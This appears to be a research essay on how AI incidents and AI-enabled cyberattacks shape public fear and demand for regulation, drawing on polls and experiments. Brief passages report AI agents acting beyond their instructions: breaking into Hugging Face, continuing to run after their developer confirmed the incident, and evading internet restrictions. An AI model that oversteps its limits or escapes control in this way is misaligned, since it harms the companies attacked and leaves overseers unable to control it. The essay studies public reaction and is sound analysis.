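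These positions are more compatible than the argument suggests. OpenAI told its models to practise hacking and removed some of their usual restrictions, but it did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. A company can be careless with a system that then does something nobody asked for. Nguyen and colleagues are less convincing when they say there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. They themselves report that OpenAI found one of the models still running on July 29, more than a week after it had confirmed its models' involvement. That could be more carelessness, but it also raises doubts about whether OpenAI could control the models.

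The choice of words could still affect how people react. Calling the agent "rogue" suggests that it can't be controlled, which should increase dread. It may also spread suspicion to other companies' agents, since people tend to treat one algorithm's failure as a sign that others will fail. They might then want a pause in development, or mandatory tests before any company releases a powerful model. Calling the incident negligence makes it more familiar, because people know that companies sometimes ignore warnings. That should reduce dread, but it gives people someone to be angry with. They would be more likely to want that one company fined, sued or inspected.

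Whether a story blames the AI or the company may therefore affect what kind of regulation people demand more than how much they demand. The machine-error experiments are only a rough guide. People blamed automated vehicles heavily for crashes even when a human driver could have intervened, so many may blame the AI even if reporters emphasise the staff's decisions. A direct test would give everyone the same facts about the Hugging Face incident and vary only whether the headline said that an AI went rogue or that a company ignored warnings. The Engagious script used the rogue-AI framing, with a model that escaped, hacked others and practised deception. Its success doesn't show how well a story about company negligence would have worked.

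Some people doubted that the disclosure was sincere, and Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reported divided reactions. Someone who thinks OpenAI was advertising its models' power will probably feel little dread and see little warning in the event. This appears to be a minority view. Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a September poll for Politico in which 26% thought AI leaders' warnings about human extinction were a marketing stunt. That question was about the leaders' warnings in general, which had also failed to move the conservatives in the July focus groups. The break-in is harder to dismiss because a second company independently detected it.

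### When incidents become common

More incidents soon followed the one involving Hugging Face. By early September, PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) was explaining a run of headlines about agents acting without supervision. On September 20, an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions during a search task and contacted an outside chatbot. International Business Times' *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within about 15 minutes, and that the company then paused training its most capable models. By November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, companies and outside researchers had disclosed at least a dozen other cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI.

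People should learn less from each incident than from the one before. In the earlier invented example, someone who thought there was a 20% chance that developers controlled their agents badly raised this to 80% after one serious break-in. By the same calculation, a second break-in would raise it to about 98%, and a third could hardly raise it further. People would then react little to news of another such incident, but they would still be worried, because they would now expect a serious break-in in most years. A pollster who measured only how much concern rose after each incident could wrongly conclude that people didn't care.

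People might become less concerned if incident after incident did little harm. Someone who has read about a dozen escapes with no injuries may decide that escapes are just a nuisance. Repetition could also increase concern by making the developer look incapable of fixing the problem. The same break-in might then cause less fear and more anger than it would have in July. The 2013 survey of older hazards found that average dread had hardly changed in 35 years, which gives some reason to doubt that dread fades quickly.

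Polls from autumn 2026 show no clear sign that concern is growing or fading. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held this view in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. The figure was 63% both in YouGov's July poll and when the Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February. The three pollsters used different samples, but their results make a big change in either direction unlikely.

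In the Politico poll in September, about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans that month worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

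These results are hard to attribute to rogue agents because other alarming news had come out by then. An Anthropic researcher had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to cooperate in slowing down. Quinnipiac's September poll has the same problem. To find out whether people react less as incidents repeat, pollsters would have to ask the same question after each new incident and check whether respondents had heard about it.

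## When attackers use AI to hack

Most people know hacking in a mild form, such as a strange card payment that the bank notices and refunds. Hacking rarely kills anyone, and its costs usually fall on many people who each lose a little and often get it back. Serious physical damage is unusual. *Fear, Uncertainty, and Dread* (Gomez and Villar, 2018) cites a count of fewer than 50 cases in which cyberattacks had noticeably damaged critical infrastructure such as power plants.

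Hacking should therefore cause only moderate dread, but people report a lot of concern about it in surveys. ESET's *Survey finds Americans view “criminal hacking” as top technology risk* describes a 2017 survey in which hacking ranked above global warming and hazardous waste. The researchers doubted the result, repeated the survey and got the same answer. ESET sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings, but Gallup also found in 2021 that Americans considered cyberterrorism the most critical threat to their country.

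These surveys measured how risky or threatening people think hacking is, not how much they dread it. In the Italian survey of digital hazards, malware scored much lower for dread than for perceived risk. People also seem to worry most about losses that a bank can refund. In Aspen Digital's *Take9* (2026), 44% of respondents said their biggest worry about the internet was crime such as fraud and identity theft, while 25% chose threats to national security and 15% the vulnerability of America's online infrastructure. In *The microfoundations of state cybersecurity*, Kostyuk and Wayne (2021) tried to explain why the public reports great concern about cybersecurity yet does little to stay safe online. Doing so little would be odd if people were terrified, although some may not know what to do.

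Ryan Shandler, a political scientist who has run many of the experiments on this subject, thinks people are terrified of cyberattacks. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, he argues that they imagine the worst because they don't understand the attacks or know who is behind them. His experiments suggest that their reaction depends heavily on whether the attack they have in mind kills anyone.

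### When a cyberattack kills

For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel television news reports about an attack on a railway. In some reports, terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In others, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The terrorists either hacked the railway or used conventional means, and a control group saw no report. All 1,848 participants then rated their support for cyber or missile strikes against the attackers on a scale from 1 to 6.

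When passengers died, people supported retaliation equally strongly whether or not the terrorists had used computers. Support was lowest when hackers had only stolen money, though the difference was modest, at about 0.4 points. Support rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each step to the right on a seven-point political scale, so politics could easily matter as much as the type of attack. The pattern came mainly from Britain and Israel, and American participants showed no such differences.

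Surprisingly, people in the control group, who had seen no attack, supported retaliation as strongly as those who had watched the deadly ones. A follow-up with 737 people found that they pictured many deaths when asked about an unspecified attack. This supports Shandler's view that people imagine the worst. It also suggests that polls can mislead, because someone asked about "an AI cyberattack" may picture trains crashing, then react much more calmly to news that hackers have copied some files.

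Snider, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, made the deaths more vivid by putting 163 Israelis in a virtual railway station, where most of them saw a train derail and explode. A news broadcast then blamed either a bomb or hackers for the same seven deaths. Support for surveillance did not differ significantly between these groups, or between them and a control group whose train arrived safely. The bomb led to more support than the hack did, but only among people who saw little threat to the country. With 59 people in each attack group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

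These experiments suggest that once people have died, the attackers' method matters fairly little. Because none of the attackers used AI, this only indirectly supports the prediction that adding AI to a cyberattack will barely change how alarming it seems.

Deaths would raise the illustrative index of alarm much more than the use of AI does. Suppose a lethal cyberattack scored 5.5 for dread instead of 4.73, and 6 for catastrophic potential instead of 4. With equal weights, its index would rise from 4.62 to 5.31, close to the 5.38 for terrorist misuse. But if people still held AI or its developer half responsible, demand for AI regulation would rise only from 1.8 to 2.2, well below the 3.4 for a rogue-agent incident.

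### Leaked data and lost power

People may see an attack as serious even if it kills no one. In *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023) asked 3,036 people in the same three countries to each read about seven invented attacks and say which were cyberterrorism. Each attack had a randomly chosen attacker, method, motive, target and outcome. People were at least as likely to call an attack cyberterrorism if it released stolen personal data as if it caused a major explosion. They were less likely to do so if the attacker was unknown, a lone hacker or an independent group of hackers.

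The result for leaked data suggests that a large leak of private records can seem like more than an ordinary crime. But people were judging whether an attack was *cyber*terrorism, and a leak fits the "cyber" part better than an explosion does. They may still find the explosion far more frightening.

Gomez and Villar asked university students to imagine being officials in an invented country. The students read that a cyberattack had hit power plants at home, in a similar country abroad, in both or in neither, and rated how threatening cyberspace was on a 10-point scale, with 5 as neutral. The table shows the averages for 120 students who were not studying computing. The figure for an attack at home alone is calculated from the other three and the overall average of 5.5.

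| Attack on power plants | Perceived threat |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
| At home only | 5.4 |
| Abroad only | 5.7 |
| Both | 6.7 |

Gomez and Villar suggest that an attack at home alone seemed routine, because its rating did not differ significantly from the rating with no attack. The evidence for this is weak, because an attack abroad was rated only about 0.3 points higher, and its rating did differ significantly from the rating with no attack. It is clearer that two attacks alarmed people more than one. People may have taken the pair as a sign that any power plant was vulnerable, as signal value would predict.

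The attacks made no significant difference to the threat ratings given by 112 computing students, whose overall average of 5.7 was slightly higher than that of the other students. Gomez and Villar take the lack of difference as evidence that knowledge reduces dread, but the computing students seem to have learned less from each attack rather than felt safer. Both groups gave just one rating of threat, which is a crude measure of dread.

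### What people want done

*Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (Snider, Shandler and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to measuring demand for regulation. The researchers showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of lethal or non-lethal cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Watching the reports increased support for strict cybersecurity rules, apparently because it made people feel more threatened. Those who saw a report of a lethal attack tended to support requiring the government to alert citizens to cyberattacks, while those who saw a non-lethal one were more supportive of oversight.

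Deaths don't increase every demand equally. This may be because an attack that kills no one looks like a failure to protect a system, which makes people want someone to check the safeguards. After a deadly attack, they may care more about being warned in time. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Support for retaliation may depend more on anger. In the railway experiment, anger helped explain why people who saw an attack wanted to strike back, while anxiety and perceived threat did not. That fits the earlier finding that anger makes people more punitive and fear makes them favour precautions. But the effect through anger was only about 0.1 points on the six-point scale, and people in the control group wanted just as much retaliation even though they had seen nothing to make them angry.

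*Cyberattacks and public opinion* describes an experiment with 2,025 Americans in which support for retaliation fell as the attacker's identity became less certain. It fell more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival. If investigators can't identify the people behind an AI-enabled cyberattack, some of the public's anger might turn towards the AI developer, whose name people may well know, but none of these experiments tested this.

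*The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Shandler, Dor and Canetti, 2022) lists three consequences: less trust in government, demands for military action and support for giving up civil liberties. Research as a whole shows that people may back retaliation, surveillance or stricter security rules after an attack. It provides almost no evidence on whether they want rules for whoever made the attackers' tools, because researchers didn't ask. Before AI, the question would have seemed strange, since few people would think of regulating the company that made a criminal's laptop.

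### The pipeline and the power grid

The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 left a much stronger public impression than the attacks on Ukraine's grid, partly because petrol stations ran out of fuel. The hackers compromised the company's billing systems, and the company itself then shut down the pipeline. A year after Ukraine's 2015 blackout, another attack briefly took a substation near Kyiv offline, and the attackers had apparently intended longer-lasting damage. An engineer might find the Kyiv attack more worrying than a shutdown chosen by a company.

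Distance probably explains part of the difference. Ukrainians who lost heating and light in December 2015 may remember the outage better than Americans do. The disruption in the United States also lasted days rather than hours, which gave reporters time to film the queues.

After the Colonial attack, some American politicians condemned the Biden administration for treating it as a crime rather than as cyberterrorism. The label could affect public demand for regulation, since calling an attack terrorism tends to increase fear and anger and to make strong counterterrorism measures seem appropriate. The label also directs attention to the attackers and away from the company they hacked.

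Four months later, a Pearson Institute/AP-NORC (2021) poll of 1,071 American adults found that 91% were at least somewhat concerned about cyberattacks on financial institutions and their own data, and 68% were very concerned. But people were already worried before the pipeline attack. Cyberterrorism had ranked as the third most critical threat in Gallup polls in earlier years, and it ranked first in February 2021. The Pearson poll also asked about banks and personal data, not fuel. The queues may have given people a vivid example of a danger they already took seriously, without making them much more concerned.

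### Attacks carried out with AI

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which its coding agent, Claude Code, had done most of the hacking. Attackers also used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, and took large amounts of private data.

Both attacks were unusually easy to attribute to AI. Anthropic named its own product, and the speed of the work in Mexico revealed that AI was involved. But neither attack closed petrol stations or cut off electricity. If visible disruption matters as much as the Colonial case suggests, most people would have had little reason to notice. The Mexican breach had more potential to alarm the public, because the stolen data was about ordinary people.

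No before-and-after poll seems to exist for the espionage campaign or the Mexican breach, so it is unclear how much either changed opinion.

The attack on Minnesota's water systems in July 2026 was closer to the kind of event that causes dread, because everyone needs water and people can't always see when it is unsafe. Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, reported that the attack targeted more than 30 community systems on July 26 and 27. The state's IT agency said it knew of no active requests for residents to change how they used water. ABC News put similar reassurance directly beneath the headline of *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). Casey (2026), in *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, wrote that Michigan had reported attacks on nine systems by August 1, and that all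 nine kept operating safely.

It would be premature to call the attacks Michigan reported AI-enabled, because investigators had not confirmed that the attackers used AI. Some people may have assumed they did, since the news broke a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident. The FBI had not publicly named a culprit when Michigan reported the attacks, although federal agencies had warned that Iranian hackers were targeting water systems. Suspicion later centred on groups linked to Iran.

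That timing also makes the polling on Hugging Face harder to interpret. YouGov's July poll ended on the 27th, the day before state officials described the water attack, so it should be largely unaffected. The Rutgers survey continued until August 1, so any comparison of its interviews before and after OpenAI's disclosure would need to account for news of the water attack in the final days.

The demands that followed were mostly about water companies. Westerling's *Minnesota Water System Attacks Prompt NAWC Call For Stronger Cybersecurity Standards* describes how the National Association of Water Companies, an industry group, called for stronger security standards. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports growing support for stricter oversight and more money for utilities. These calls resemble what the Israeli participants wanted after a non-lethal attack. But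 an industry group doesn't represent the public, and it may want standards that its members already meet.

A real attack may also change fewer minds than a simulated one. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) surveyed people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital and found that they interpreted the attack to fit what they already thought about cyber threats. An AI-enabled cyberattack might therefore frighten people who already fear AI and affect others little.

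### Better defences or stricter limits

Many people expect AI-enabled cyberattacks to create demand for defensive AI instead of limits on AI development. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it disclosed the espionage campaign, saying that the abilities attackers had misused also make its models crucial for defence. A system that can find a weakness in a hospital's network can help the hospital fix it. If a law kept such systems off the market, criminals might still get them elsewhere, while law-abiding hospitals would not have them.

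Voters who blame China or Russia for an attack might see limits on American AI companies as helping the enemy. In the Pearson poll, 73% of Americans saw China as one of the biggest threats to the country's cybersecurity, and 72% said the same of Russia.

Buying AI defences means trusting the companies that sell them, and many people don't. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the big AI companies. Tobacco and gambling firms are far less popular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* But people who distrust an AI company may dislike being told to buy more of its products as a defence against their misuse.

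YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), from September 25, also asked Britons more directly about AI companies' ability to control their models and prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. This is a better question about AI-enabled cyberattacks than most because it treats the developer as responsible for what others do with its product. However, low confidence could lead to either demand.

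Americans appear willing to support some limits on AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority favour making these companies meet independent safety benchmarks. This suggests that people want more than better defences. The poll doesn't show that a cyberattack would increase this already high support, and a benchmark is much milder than a ban.

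The choice between defences and limits may depend partly on how pollsters ask the question. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 want both AI defences for hospitals and limits on developers. Another 20 want only defences, 10 want only limits and 10 want neither. When asked about each policy separately, 80 support defences and 70 support limits. If people can pick only one, and two thirds of those who want both pick defences, the totals are 60 for defences and 30 for limits. Limits then look unpopular, even though 70 people want them.

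An experiment could test the argument properly. All participants would read about the same ransom attack on a hospital, but only half would learn that AI had carried out most of it. They would then rate their support for each of several policies, including AI defences, security rules for hospitals, safety tests for developers and a ban on releasing the most capable models. If the argument is right, mentioning AI should increase support for AI defences but have little effect on support for the safety tests or the ban.

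The researchers should also vary whether the hospital already had AI defences. People accept the case for defensive AI most easily while they believe it will work. If the hospital had bought the best defensive system available and still lost its patient records, more people might ask why anyone had been allowed to release the attackers' system.

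## Which incident people fear more, and what they ask for

After two months of news about stray AI agents, Americans were still more worried about people misusing AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 52% of adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. 2% volunteered that neither would, and 12% gave no opinion. Even so, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

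### Human misuse and autonomous agents

This result does not fit well with the idea that people most fear whatever is newest. Criminals and terrorists have always misused new tools, whereas software that breaks into a company without orders has appeared only recently. The timing should also have made people more worried about the agents, since the Hugging Face incident had happened not long before and the poll followed a round of public warnings about rogue AI. Yet the ranking was much the same as in 2018, when Americans thought it slightly more important to manage AI-assisted cyberattacks than critical failures of AI systems.

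However, the poll's option for human misuse was broader than its option for rogue agents. Human misuse includes attacks by terrorists and ransom gangs, scams, fake videos and government surveillance. Many people have experienced at least one of these, but hardly anyone has encountered a rogue agent. If Quinnipiac had split misuse into terrorism, crime and abuse by governments, each might have drawn about 17%, and rogue agents would have come first with the same 33%.

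A forced choice also hides how worried people are. Someone who would rate their worry about misuse at 9 out of 10 and about agents at 8 gives the same answer as someone who would rate them 9 and 1.

More importantly, Quinnipiac asked about worry, not what people would want done after an incident. The 52% therefore fits the prediction that terrorist misuse will cause the most dread, but it is little evidence for or against the prediction that rogue-agent incidents will create the most demand for rules on developers.

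People who worry more about human misuse and people who worry more about agents seem to want much the same thing. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Even if the 14% who did not were all in the misuse group, 38 of that group's 52 percentage points, or 73%, would still support standards. The same calculation for the agents group gives a minimum of 19 of 33 points, or 58%. The real figures are probably higher in both groups, because the 14% are unlikely to all be in one of them.

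Knowing little about AI doesn't seem to make people more worried about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found something similar for regulation in a much larger survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI were more supportive of regulating it than those who did not.

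But Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who considered AI's consequences for society unpredictable had a stronger preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation. These two results are compatible, because a person can know a lot about AI and conclude that nobody knows where it will lead. They also match the 2013 survey of older hazards, in which newness and lack of knowledge had opposite effects on perceived risk.

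The evidence on unpredictability is limited to a single question. People who find AI unpredictable probably also tend to find it risky, and Lundgren and Tallberg compared people on each attitude separately, so they can't show that unpredictability matters by itself. Still, an incident that makes AI look harder to predict may lead people to want more caution, even if it does little damage.

### Concrete harms and distant catastrophes

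Americans and Britons are also more worried about problems AI already causes than about a future catastrophe. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the two countries. Participants saw headlines about either AI as a catastrophic risk, present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

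Hoes and Gilardi's main finding was that talk of catastrophe does not distract people from present harms. This suggests that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the dangers of AI. News of a rogue agent could make them more afraid of agents without making them less afraid of criminals.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test, run by campaigners, of which messages people find most compelling. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least.

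Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mostly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, came last overall. Weapons are the closest theme to terrorist misuse and existential risk is the closest to a rogue agent, so the order agrees with Quinnipiac's. The second match is loose, because an AI system that steals the answers to a test is very different from one that wipes out humanity.

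The method also only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Finding a message compelling is different from supporting a policy.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The first reason is hard to reconcile with research on terrorism, in which reminders of death get plenty of attention. The third is more convincing. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Americans hardly ever searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Searches are a weak measure of political demand, since some people were probably just curious, but a single death that any parent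 could imagine seems to have prompted more interest in regulation than years of warnings that AI could kill billions.

An incident may therefore matter most because it turns a forecast into something that has happened. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) can be read this way, since the story of the Hugging Face break-in persuaded people whom executives' warnings had not persuaded.

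By October 2026, security may have overtaken jobs as a concern about AI. Navigator Research asked Americans to pick their top two concerns about AI from a list (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Safety and security came first with 44%, while the economy and the effects on society each got 35%. A summer of break-ins could explain the change from a year earlier, but so could the list, which combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity into a single safety and security option.

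### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the type of AI incident while keeping the damage the same, then measured support for AI policy. Existing studies each cover part of this. Some compare terrorism with accidents, some machines with people, and others headlines about different AI risks.

A suitable experiment would need one kind of damage that all three incidents could plausibly cause. Suppose a chlorine leak at a waterworks kills four people and injures sixty. Researchers could randomly assign participants to five groups:

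- The first reads that terrorists caused the leak with a chatbot's help.
- The second reads that an AI agent, told only to cut the plant's costs, changed the settings by itself.
- The third reads that a gang used AI to take over the controls and demand a ransom.
- The fourth reads that a worn valve failed and that no AI was involved.
- The fifth reads nothing.

Comparing the first three groups with the fourth would separate the reaction to AI from the reaction to the deaths. The fifth group would show what people wanted before they heard about any leak.

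Participants would then rate their dread, the chance of another leak, and how responsible the attackers, the AI system, its developer and the waterworks each were. Next they would say how strict the rules on AI developers should be, and how important AI was compared with other political issues. Repeating the questions some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 70% of one group supports a ban on releasing the most capable models, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75% in another. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs about

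$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

people, or 6,250 in all. A scale of strictness is more efficient than a yes-or-no question. If an incident moved the average answer by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 390 people per group would be enough.

Without this experiment, the best available evidence is what people say they want when no particular incident is in front of them.

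### Safety standards, off switches and bans

Most Americans want AI companies to continue their work under supervision. The table shows support for several measures. The figures from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) come from a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The survey ran on June 10 and 11, about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident.

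| Measure | In favour | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% | 6% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% | AI Policy Institute, June |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% | AI Policy Institute, June |
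| More regulation in general | 66% | 12% want less | Navigator Research, October |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55% | 26% | AI Policy Institute, June |

The first figure is the most impressive because Quinnipiac's question mentioned a drawback. The statements about the off switch and AI smarter than humans mentioned none, and people in surveys tend to agree with what an interviewer proposes. The off-switch statement also didn't explain what the switch would be. Some people may have imagined cutting the power to a data centre and others withdrawing a model from customers, so they might disagree once they had to choose.

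An off switch is meant for cases where people lose control of a system, so support for one is especially relevant to rogue agents. That support had already reached 86% before most people had heard of an agent breaking into anything.

Support for a halt is much harder to measure. It ranges from about a fifth to nearly two thirds of the public, depending on the alternative the pollster offers.

| Choice | Support for a halt |
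|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | 21% |
| Four options for the pace of development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% |
| Whether AI is advanced enough to justify a pause (September poll for Politico) | 48% |
| No regulation, or a ban on more powerful AI (AI Policy Institute) | 63% |

All of these halts would be temporary or conditional. Quinnipiac's option, for example, was to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Even so, 47% chose to slow development instead, and CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

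The first and last rows of the table come from the same voters. Only 21% chose the ban when standards were also an option, but 63% chose it when the alternative was no rules. The AI Policy Institute interprets this to mean that voters object to leaving AI unregulated more than they want to prohibit it, and that seems right. Answers about data centres followed the same pattern. Support for keeping them out of the local area fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would have to follow safety rules.

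But the choices weren't quite fair to opponents of regulation. Mandatory standards were described as preventing AI from being used to make biological weapons or from evading human control. The unregulated option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users. A supporter of light regulation might have described both differently, for example by mentioning new medicines that strict rules could delay. The same survey asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. That 19-point range is larger than any change in national opinion that pollsters have so far found after an AI incident.

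These results suggest that public demand for a halt after an incident may depend on what other protections people think they can get. Many will probably accept testing and inspections if the government responds to a break-in that way, but some of the same people may decide that a ban is the only protection left if it does nothing.

### How much room an incident has

So many people already want safety standards that an incident can hardly persuade many more. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported them, 9% opposed them and 5% gave no clear answer. Even if an incident won over all of those without a clear answer and a third of the opponents, support would rise by only 8 points.

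This was true well before the summer of 2026. In an October 2025 poll published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 76% of adults said companies should have to prove their systems were safe before release (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). In a Fox News poll that December, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

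When support is already this high, a weak reaction to an incident is hard to interpret. If support for standards stayed at 86% after a catastrophic AI accident, a pollster might report that the accident made no difference, even though millions of people had moved from mild support to anger. Questions about intensity leave somewhat more room to detect a change, though the starting point is still high. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% called it very important to establish guardrails for AI and another 17% called it somewhat important.

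Support is even lower when questions ask people to give something up. Only 30% wanted to stop AI development in September, and Rutgers researchers found over the summer that 59% wanted AI strictly regulated. An incident could raise either figure by 20 points without reaching a ceiling. Pollsters comparing the effects of different incidents would therefore learn more from these questions than from asking whether people favour safety.

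### Priority and opinion

Incidents may have more influence on how much AI matters to people than on what they think should be done about it. Navigator found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Over the same ten months, the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress tripled, from 7% to 21%.

Support for more regulation and the priority people gave AI rose equally in proportion to the number of people who could still change their minds. The share who did not want more regulation fell by 6 points from 40% in December, a 15% drop. The share who did not rank AI in their top five fell by 14 points from 93%, also a 15% drop.

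The timing of the rise is better evidence that the priority people give AI responds to events. The share who ranked AI in their top five rose by 4 points between December and August, about half a point a month. It then rose by 5 points a month, from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in early October.

The rise in support for more regulation may simply have continued an earlier trend. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in February and March to 68% between June 16 and July 19, or by 2.5 points before rounding. The second survey ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident cannot have affected it. Over about four months, the increase was 0.6 points a month, the same rate as Navigator's 6 points over ten months. In Quinnipiac's polls, the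 share who thought government was not doing enough rose slightly more slowly, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

| Poll and period | Rise in support for regulation | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, April 2025 to March 2026 | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early spring to early summer 2026 | 2.5 points | 0.6 |
| Navigator Research, December 2025 to October 2026 | 6 points | 0.6 |

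These rates are rough because the questions differed and each rise has a margin of error. Annenberg's change could be anywhere from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7. Among the 1,241 people interviewed both times, the average rise was 3.4 points, just short of statistical significance. But nothing in the table suggests that demand for regulation grew faster after July.

The rise in priority is also hard to attribute to the Hugging Face incident alone. Most of it came in September and October, whereas much of a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 should have appeared by August. By the autumn, there had been more incidents, leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. Several alarming stories in a row may raise priority more than any one of them, or candidates may have persuaded voters to care by talking about AI so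 much.

By October the increase had lasted at least two months, longer than a brief reaction to one news story, but it is unclear whether it will continue. AI was level with crime and taxes, but about three times as many people chose inflation and living costs (61%), and about twice as many chose the economy (44%) or healthcare (41%). People can name only five issues, so a recession could push AI back out of the list even if nobody's opinion of it changed.

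Annenberg's surveys also show that attitudes can change quickly without an AI disaster. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The entire rise came from strong opposition, which increased from 31% to 44%. Yet the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. People seem to have become more opposed to local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI.

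In Quinnipiac's March poll, opponents of local data centres most often gave electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) as reasons. These are less dramatic than an escaped AI agent, but people see them in their bills every month. By the same reasoning, an AI-enabled cyberattack that closes the local hospital may change more minds than a more unusual break-in at a company most people have never heard of.

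### Democrats and Republicans

The gap between the parties depends on whether a question names a safeguard or asks people to judge how things are going.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| More regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
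| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
| A guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% | 5 points |

The second row comes from the survey of 2,140 adults that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. With a Republican in the White House, saying that government has done too little requires Republicans to criticize their own side but lets Democrats criticize their opponents. People can support an off switch without criticizing either party. Differences between the surveys may also explain some of the pattern, since the AI Policy Institute recruited likely voters from online panels that anyone can join.

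Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center called the relative lack of polarization over AI "particularly striking", given how divided the parties are on almost everything else. The survey company Verasight found that both parties favour some regulation but that Democrats want considerably more. Concern about job losses was more evenly spread, with 78% agreement.

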